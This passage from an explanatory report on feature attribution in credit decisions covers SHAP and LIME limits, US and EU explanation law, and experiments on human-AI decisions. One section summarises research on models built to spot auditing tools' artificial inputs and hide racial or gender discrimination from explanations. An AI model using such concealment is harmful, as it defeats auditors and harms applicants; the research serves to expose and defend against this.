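- A method is complete if the contributions sum to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
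- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

Suppose two models score applicants using only years employed, x, and applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 6 years. One model gives a score of x² and the other gives (6 − x)². The average score is 12 in both. An applicant with 3 years of employment scores 9 in both, so completeness fixes the contribution of years employed at 9 − 12 = −3 in both. Another half year would raise the first score to 12.25 but lower the second to 6.25. An applicant who knows only the −3 can't tell whether staying in the job would help.

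Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist very generally. For any behaviour of the model as one feature varies within a small range around the case, and for any number, there is a model that behaves that way within the range and for which the feature's contribution equals that number. They construct it by keeping the model unchanged inside the range and changing it outside, which shifts the average over the baseline enough to produce the chosen contribution.

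A rising model and a falling one can have the same attribution, so a rule that uses only the attribution can't tell them apart. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models 90% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 10% of the time. Guessing "rising" 90% of the time, without using the attribution, would do as well.

The theorem requires that the feature take a range of values, that the baseline include cases outside the small range, and that the class of possible models include ones that bend in the required way. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not. Anyone who knows that the loan formula is linear can recover the weights exactly by dividing each contribution by the applicant's difference from the average on that feature: −10 ÷ −10 = 1 for income, −6 ÷ 3 = −2 for debt, and −9 ÷ −3 = 3 for years employed.

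The paper applies the result to three questions a user might have:

1. Is the output sensitive to small changes in this feature?
2. Should I raise or lower this feature to get a better result?
3. Does the model respond to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

For very small changes to the input, the model's slope at the case correctly gives the change in output, but SHAP may not. The theorem does not apply to explanations of why the output differs from the baseline. Completeness means that the contributions add up to that difference.

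People have drawn the conclusions the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. But a value near zero can also come from effects that cancel out, as with the hour of the day in the bike model.

A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for a very simple family of one-variable curves, under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the contribution differs from the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They measured each feature's true effect by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated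 Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

However, the test of the second question used a crude rule, under which a high enough contribution counted as advice to raise the feature. The rule would fail even on the loan formula, where the applicant should raise both income and years employed, but both have negative contributions because the applicant is below average on them. Some of SHAP's poor performance may therefore come from the rule rather than the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because it matched how other researchers had used the scores, so the experiment is better evidence about common practice than about the most anyone could learn from SHAP.

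### Asking the model directly

The paper proposes defining the question exactly and then running the model on cases that answer it. The officer and the applicant can both get their answers this way without an attribution. To find out whether an income of 62 would change the recommendation, the officer can enter 62 and see a score of 52. If the applicant wants to know whether another year in the job would be enough, the bank can enter 3 years and see a score of 33, which is still a refusal.

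Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature. They assume a limit, L, on how fast the output can change. A user tries n random values within a distance δ of the case and looks for a change larger than ε. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, according to the paper.

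A computer can easily run a credit model 20,000 times, but testing an image with thousands of pixels would need far more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that efficient methods with guarantees are still missing. These tests also require access to the model. The officer may have it on her screen, but the applicant can't query it unless the lender provides a way.

### When methods disagree

Companies that use these tools often run several and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

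Almost all interviewees thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as LIME and SHAP do on the refused loan. LIME's top two features are years employed and debt. SHAP's top two, when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, are income and years employed. The lists share one feature out of two, so feature agreement for k = 2 is one half. The methods also give income opposite signs. LIME's is positive because a higher income raises the score, while SHAP's is negative because this applicant's income is below average.

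Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different kinds of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. This is more worrying than the disagreement itself, because a data scientist who knew what each method measured could often choose the one that suited the task.

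Later papers try to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods or to explain it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would help a data scientist, but two methods that agree can both be wrong. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the way software displays the scores and to the choice of baseline, which can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from methods that follow different axioms or use different baselines.

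*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked version of the proof, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Complete here means ranking every feature, not summing to the right total. Suppose a bank's loan model uses income and savings, which rise and fall together. Two versions of the model may predict equally well, although one relies more on income and the other more on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one version and savings first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't leave the two features tied. An applicant who reapplies after the bank routinely retrains its model could therefore get a different main reason for the decision, even though their finances and the quality of the model haven't changed.

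### Hiding a feature from the explanation

Someone can also make these methods fail on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will check it with one of these tools. LIME and the usual version of SHAP both run the model on altered cases, many of which look nothing like real people. A classifier can learn to tell these altered cases from real ones.

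Slack and colleagues built models that detect whether a case looks real or artificial. The models decide real-looking cases purely by race or gender, and artificial-looking cases using something harmless. The researchers tested them on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and about 1,000 German loan applicants. The models discriminated against real people, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP did not reveal it.

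This attack shows that an innocent-looking attribution isn't enough to clear a model whose owner has a motive to deceive. It is weak evidence about honest lenders, who have no reason to build a detector for unrealistic cases. The attack works because the tools run the model on such cases, and Kumar and colleagues later cited it in their objection to them. Filling in missing features with realistic values should make the attack harder. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. An auditor could also compare the model's decisions on real files from men and women, since the model would have to discriminate openly on real files for its discrimination to have any effect.

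### Right answers to other questions

Some critics think the problem lies in the Shapley value itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that is relevant, and can give a relevant feature zero. A feature counts as relevant here if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A related paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" and predicts that it will mislead decision-makers.

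An applicant with the average income of 50 illustrates the dispute. If the debt is still 8 and the employment record still 2 years, the score is 50 − 16 + 6 = 40, a refusal. Income gets a contribution of zero because it equals the average. But the debt and employment record alone don't guarantee refusal, since someone with the same two figures and an income of 60 would pass. Income is therefore relevant to the refusal even though its contribution is zero.

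Defenders of attribution would reply that both statements are true. The applicant scored 15 points below the average applicant, and income had nothing to do with that gap. Whether a higher income would have changed the result is a separate question that the attribution was not meant to answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this reply. The survey traces the differences between methods to a few choices, including which baseline to use, how to treat absent features, and which variants of a case count as close to it. It argues that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated these choices, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions.

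The reply is mathematically convincing. It accounts for the three models with contributions of 50 and 50, the two rankings of the refused applicant's figures, and most of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns questions about change. It works less well when people disagree about what an attribution should measure, as in the removals company case, because stating the choice doesn't show an auditor which choice is right.

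The reply also relies on users understanding what SHAP calculates, which is a lot to expect. Kumar and colleagues describe a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what it calculates and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Loan officers and applicants will rarely know more than those data scientists. A checklist for researchers won't reach these users, but a lender could at least replace the heading "importance" on its chart with "effect on your score compared with the average applicant".

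## Which reasons to disclose: credit law, data protection law and their critics

The mathematics of attribution does not determine which comparison group to use, but American credit law requires lenders to give the people they refuse a short list of reasons. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act adds another such right. All of these rules are for the person the decision is about.

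### Principal reasons in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant about their right to receive them. Congress meant the reasons to be educational. Barocas and colleagues quote a passage from the Act's legislative history in which legislators wanted applicants to learn whether the problem was, for example, a recent change of job or too many existing debts, instead of only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

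The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on Regulation B. Several rules in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* affect which features an applicant hears about:

- The lender must disclose the principal reasons. The regulation sets no number, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must be the actual ones. If the age of a car was a principal reason, the lender must list it, even if its connection to creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant.
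- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
- If a single fact leads to automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name it.

The commentary also covers decisions that involve both a scoring model and a person. If an applicant fails on the score, the reasons must come from the scored features. If the applicant passes but a loan officer refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both.

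A list of the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score does not meet the requirement, because the score may be only part of the lender's decision. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four of those factors, or five in some cases.

For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary describes two ways to select the reasons. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. As shown earlier for the refused loan, income is the leading reason under the first baseline and years employed under the second, and the lender may use either.

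The choice of comparison group matters little for the loan model, because a notice with four reasons can include all three features. In a model with hundreds of features, changing the comparison group could remove a feature from the notice. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. This gives lenders a lot of discretion, because the two methods can produce different results. Barocas and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether lenders use these methods.

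Both methods date from 1985 and assume that each factor earns its own points, as in the loan formula. When features interact, there may be no separate points to compare. The lender then needs a method like SHAP and has to decide what it means to leave a feature out. The commentary gives no guidance on that decision.

### American guidance on AI credit decisions

The CFPB published two circulars that bear on AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 concerned the proper use of the sample forms for notices. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website.

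They were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's notice, which calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using them in consumer lawsuits.

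Regulation B and its commentary remained in force in August 2026. The commentary on notices does not mention AI, but it makes no exception for complex models. A lender that uses a complex model still has to give its actual reasons, because that duty does not depend on the circulars.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU)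 decided that it did.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, but the score it supplied suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. To let her check the company's account, the expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

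The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. It reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and must show the person which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

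This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 partly as a way to satisfy the GDPR. However, a single counterfactual might not be enough. If the lender told the refused applicant only that an income of 60 would have led to acceptance, the applicant would not learn that the lender had also used their debt and employment record. An American notice listing "income", "debt" and "length of employment" would name all three features but not show what would have changed the result. Neither explanation would reveal an error in the recorded debt. To find one, a European applicant can use a separate part of the same right, which gives people access to their own data so that they can check it.

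Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the interests in each case. The CJEU also found that Austria's general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

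Because the right covers only decisions made without human involvement, it could exclude applicants whose cases go to a loan officer. A 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA narrows this gap. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An applicant may therefore have the right if the lender nearly always follows an agency's score, but may not if a loan officer weighs the score against the rest of the file.

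### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, notes that, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even when a human makes the decision based on the AI's output. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

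It is hard to tell when this right takes effect. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, while the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, and the new timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes no exception for it.

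In practice, applicants may have to wait, because the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part of Chapter III and a lender could argue that its model does not yet count as one. The Omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption also covers Article 86, so a private lender that kept its present model might never owe anyone an explanation under that article. A court would have to settle these questions. The duty to tell people that a lender is using a high-risk system on them is also postponed, so some applicants won't know that there is a system to ask about.

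### The case for a short list

It makes sense to give applicants a few features instead of a full account, because a credit model may use hundreds of features and an applicant who received advice about all of them would probably not know where to start. The CFPB's doubts about disclosing more than four reasons and the CJEU's rejection of complex formulas both reflect limits on what people can read and use.

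Short lists are also easy to produce because, as Barocas and colleagues acknowledge, a lender can generate them automatically without simplifying or publishing its model. A lender that properly uses the official sample forms also satisfies the duty to give reasons, according to Regulation B's appendix as reproduced on CustomsMobile.

Regulators can also enforce a short list more easily. An examiner can compare the reasons on a notice with the factors the lender scored and see whether the notice omitted an important one. Checking whether a long technical document helped an applicant understand the decision would be much harder. Even one word can help an applicant contest a refusal if it accurately states the lender's reason. Someone who has never been bankrupt but sees "bankruptcy" on the notice knows what to dispute.

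### What has to be true for the reasons to help

Barocas and colleagues argue that listed features are useful to applicants only if certain assumptions hold, which advocates of such explanations easily overlook and rarely justify. The example of the refused loan can be used to test these assumptions.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. People increase their income by finding a new job, getting a raise or working more hours, and these actions can affect other features. The counterfactual with an income of 60 held years employed constant, but a new job would reset years employed to zero.

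| What happens | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income changes, as in the counterfactual | 60 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| The applicant takes a new job that pays 60 | 60 | 8 | 0 | 44 |
| The applicant stays two more years and gets a raise to 54 | 54 | 8 | 4 | 50 |

The applicant who changes jobs reaches the recommended income and still fails, while the one who stays passes with a lower income. People can also change a feature in ways the lender did not intend, such as paying off the recorded debt with a private loan from a relative, which would raise the score without reducing what they owe. Reliable advice requires knowing what causes each feature to change, and a model that only predicts repayment does not contain that information.

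Finding the smallest change also requires a common scale for the features, so that years of employment can be weighed against sums of money. Methods for producing counterfactuals usually take this scale from the training data, by measuring how much people typically differ on each feature. Two lenders that use the same formula but have different data can therefore give the same applicant different advice. The applicant could reach the pass mark with 20 thousand more in income or just under seven more years in the job. If a year is equivalent to 5 thousand of income on one lender's scale, the extra years are equivalent to about 33 thousand, so that lender recommends a higher income. If a year is equivalent to 2 thousand on the other lender's scale, the extra years are equivalent to about 13 thousand, so that lender recommends staying in the job longer.

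Barocas and colleagues think it would make more sense to compare changes by the money, effort or time they would require of the applicant. But these requirements differ from person to person, and the lender rarely knows them. This problem is less serious for principal reasons selected by the CFPB's methods, because points already provide a common scale.

Advice should favour features that are easy to change, but someone who suspects discrimination most needs to hear about the ones they can't change. A counterfactual that mentioned only debt could hide the fact that the decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race.

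The features in a notice also affect more than the loan. An applicant who is offered a job with better health insurance might turn it down because the notice lists "length of employment", even if the new job would be better for them overall. A higher income would improve much more than their credit, so it might be worth pursuing even if another change would get them the loan sooner. Features that the lender leaves out can also cause problems. The counterfactual with an income of 46 and a debt of 1 doesn't warn the applicant against changing jobs. If they reach both figures by taking a new job, they will score 46 − 2 + 0 = 44 and fail.

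Finally, the model has to be stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Stability may not hold, because lenders regularly retrain credit models. Suppose the applicant's income reaches 60 after a year in the same job, but the lender has meanwhile increased the weight on debt from 2 to 3. The new score is 60 − 24 + 9 = 45, so the applicant is refused again. Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, which would oblige the lender to accept this applicant. That would be fair to someone who spent a year following the advice, but the lender would have to make loans that look too risky on its newer data. A time limit on the promise might be a reasonable compromise.

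In a monotonic model, moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the result worse. The loan formula meets this condition. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that does not, because it scores people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more. An applicant who waited too long would get a lower score, and could not tell from a notice listing only "length of employment" whether their record was too short or too long.

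Credit decisions usually have more than two outcomes, because the lender also sets an interest rate. If a lender charged a high rate for scores from 50 to 64 and a lower rate from 65 upwards, an explanation of how to reach 50 would lead the applicant to the more expensive loan, and they might never learn that a cheaper one was available.

Most of these objections apply to explanations used as advice. They matter less to an applicant who wants to know what counted against them or whether the lender's records are correct. The argument is also conceptual, as Barocas and colleagues did not measure how often applicants follow an explanation and then fail. They call for research on what people do after a refusal, including how earlier applicants succeeded.

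### Who decides what the applicant learns

Explanations are supposed to give applicants more control over their lives. But a lender that wants to pick the most useful features to disclose has to judge what is good for the applicant, and it can't do that well without knowing about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. A lender that searched applicants' social media to tailor its advice would invade their privacy, and people might change or hide their friendships to protect their credit.

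Barocas and colleagues concede that some people would give up information in return for better advice, as clients do with lawyers. But lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally have no such duty to applicants. The researchers therefore suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

Without a precise rule for selecting reasons, whoever selects them can put their own interests first. A lender could give a counterfactual explanation that tells applicants how to qualify for the interest rate most profitable to the lender, or choose a comparison group that keeps an embarrassing feature off the notice. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it does not define precisely what makes a reason principal. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations.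 This could add as little as one sentence to the notice. For example, a lender using one of the CFPB's methods could state that it compared the applicant with people who narrowly passed.

Applicants could also make more of the choices themselves. A lender could offer several counterfactuals, or a tool that shows how the score would change with different figures, like the credit score simulator from Credit Karma, a personal finance company. But each answer reveals something about the model. Suppose the applicant knows that their score is 30 and that the formula is linear. If the tool shows a score of 31 with an income of 41, 32 with a debt of 7, and 33 with 3 years of employment, they can work out the whole formula. A more complex model would take many more queries to reconstruct, but a lender worried about competitors or gaming would still have a reason to limit queries.

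The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets resolves only part of this conflict. It lets an authority or court examine what a company wants to keep secret, which helps someone already disputing a decision. But an applicant who just wants to know whether to change jobs before reapplying is unlikely to go to court to find out.

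## Whether explanations improve decisions: controlled experiments

A loan officer may believe an explanation helped her and still make the wrong decision. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give explanations to some people but not others and compare how often each group is right. These experiments test whether explanations help decision-makers judge recommendations. They reveal little about whether explanations help applicants, who need to contest the decision or learn what to do next.

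### The standard design

Suppose a bank has 100 old applications and knows which borrowers repaid. It randomly divides its loan officers into three groups. One group judges the applications alone, another also sees the model's recommendations (AI-only support), and a third sees the recommendations with explanations. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
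|---|---|
| Officers alone | 65 |
| Officers with AI-only support | 75 |
| Officers with AI and explanations | 77 |
| The model alone | 80 |

AI recommendations alone raise the number of correct decisions from 65 to 75, and adding explanations raises it to 77. A researcher who left out the AI-only group would see only the 12-point gap between 65 and 77, and might credit explainable AI with an improvement that came mostly from the recommendations.

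Synergy for the officers with explanations is 77 − 80 = −3. The baseline is the model's score because the model alone does better than the officers alone. The explanations helped, but the bank would have made more correct decisions by following the model every time.

A 2025 count of 18,254 papers on explainability found that only 128, about 0.7%, included any kind of study with people. Many studies with people don't measure the quality of their decisions. Haag assessed 444 articles in full for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate experiments, and could use only 27. Of the rejected articles, 101 did not measure how well people performed the task and 82 had no suitable control group.

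### The average gain from explanations

The 27 articles in Haag's meta-analysis contain 33 studies. All used tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a hotel review is fake or whether a borrower will repay. To combine results from such different tasks, the meta-analysis divides each difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

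| Comparison | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the officers' scores on the 100 applications had a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 0.09 would mean 0.9 more correct decisions per 100, and a difference of 0.52 would mean about five more. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 also means that a randomly chosen officer with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen officer with AI-only support about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

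A gain this small can still matter to a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year, since it would get about 900 more of them right. But the interval is wide for this purpose, from 100 to 1,600 extra correct decisions, and the bank would have to weigh these against the cost of producing and reading the explanations.

The size of the effect also helps explain why results differ between experiments. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. Smaller experiments will often miss a gain of that size, and the significant gains they do find will tend to be overestimates.

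Weak methods may account for part of the average gain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which can arise when groups differ before the experiment begins or when researchers exclude many participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 over AI-only support in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer statistically significant.

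The loss of significance matters less than it seems to, because the estimate barely changed. In another check, Haag removed five unusually high or low results, and the gain was 0.10 and remained significant. The average effect is most likely small and positive, but zero is hard to rule out.

Feature attribution added 0.11 over AI-only support (interval 0.02 to 0.19). The effects of example-based explanations (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) were not significant. These results don't show that attribution is the best format, because the three types did not differ significantly from one another, and the interval for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) is wide enough that they could be better or worse than attribution.

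Haag argues that the type of explanation matters less than whether it suits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore how a model behaves but slow down someone who only has to choose between two labels. Even attribution can harm decisions in a task close to lending. In an experiment by Bauer and colleagues, which Haag includes, participants decided whether to invest in borrowers. LIME scores changed how much weight they gave each of a borrower's characteristics, which sometimes led them to follow incorrect predictions and do worse than people who received predictions without explanations.

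The meta-analysis covers only accuracy, so explanations could still save time or teach people something useful. It also excludes experiments in which people saw the explanation after the task, as preparation for the next one. This may put counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage if their main use is learning.

### Synergy and outcome feedback

Synergy and the gain over AI-only support can have opposite signs. In the invented experiment, explanations added 2 correct decisions while synergy was −3. Suppose instead that the officers get 78 decisions right alone, the model gets 76, and the officers get 85 with AI-only support but 83 with explanations. With explanations, they make 2 fewer correct decisions than with AI-only support, yet synergy is 83 − 78 = +5.

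If a bank's officers must make the final decision anyway, the bank has to choose what to show them, so it should care about the gain over AI-only support. Synergy matters more to a bank that is deciding whether to involve a person at all.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, and neither explanations nor confidence scores removed this shortfall. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

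In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 publications because they suspected that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session and never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Only ten publications included conditions with outcome feedback. The table shows average synergy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

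| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| Explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among experiments with explanations, synergy was about 0.60 higher in those that also gave feedback, although the interval for that difference starts at zero. There was no good evidence that feedback made a difference in experiments without explanations.

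Feedback could make explanations useful. An officer who learns the outcome of every case might notice that the model is usually wrong when it bases a refusal on a short employment record. She could then override those recommendations and follow the rest. Without feedback, she would see the same explanations but could not learn which ones to distrust.

The evidence for this is weak. None of the 74 publications randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the pattern remained, but this can't correct for factors nobody recorded. The estimate of +0.30 also comes from just 24 results in at most five publications, and its interval includes zero.

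Some results may understate the benefit of feedback. Most papers report average accuracy over the whole session, which mixes early decisions with decisions made after people had learned from the feedback. Only three of the ten papers that included feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

Berger's figure of −0.31 for explanations without feedback is compatible with Haag's gain of 0.09. If the AI was far more accurate than the participants, explanations might have brought them closer to its accuracy but still left them short of it. The table also does not show that explanations reduce synergy when there is no feedback, because the experiments with and without explanations used different tasks and models, and their intervals overlap.

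The idea would be hard to apply in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little from late or noisy feedback.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The gains in some experiments were far larger than Haag's average. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heatmaps on people whose jobs involved work similar to the experimental tasks, because many earlier experiments had used laypeople or simplified tasks.

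At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. They received the AI's score either alone or with a heatmap.

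Because most of the images showed nothing wrong, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage correct on images with a problem and the percentage correct on images without one. Someone who approved every image would score 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
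| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 among the radiologists. On Haag's scale, these gains are roughly 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations. People with heatmaps took no longer to decide than people without them.

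The explanations led the factory workers to follow more of the AI's correct predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. The radiologists also followed more of the correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones. The heatmaps made them agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right. They raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions.

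The AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes in each experiment, missing two problems and raising three false alarms. The comparison between 57.7% and 50.8% for wrong predictions therefore depends on five X-rays, and other mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

Neither experiment had a group working without AI, so Senoner and colleagues could not measure synergy. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both experiments, people with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73% of the factory workers with heatmaps beat it. But the radiologists might have done just as well without any AI, since even those without heatmaps found far more lesions than it did (90.4% against 71.4%).

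The main results exclude eight of the 56 factory workers, six because they ran out of time and two because they approved every board. The researchers had set these exclusion rules in advance, and including the eight did not change the conclusion. Problems were more common in the images than in normal work, so the gain might be different on an ordinary shift.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

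The average gain from explanations is much smaller than the gain factory workers can get from heatmaps. One possible reason, argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), is that explanations produce synergy only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. An explanation may describe the model's reasoning accurately without letting people do this.

In the paper's main example, a person has to decide whether to believe an AI's answer that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, they must trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI highlights a route, they can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a route.

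Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, they can accept those and classify the remaining images themselves. Their accuracy then rises from 80% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

To test the idea against the evidence, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments:

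- In 21, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification, and there was no synergy.
- In 3, it did not allow verification and there was synergy, but people achieved synergy without the explanation too.
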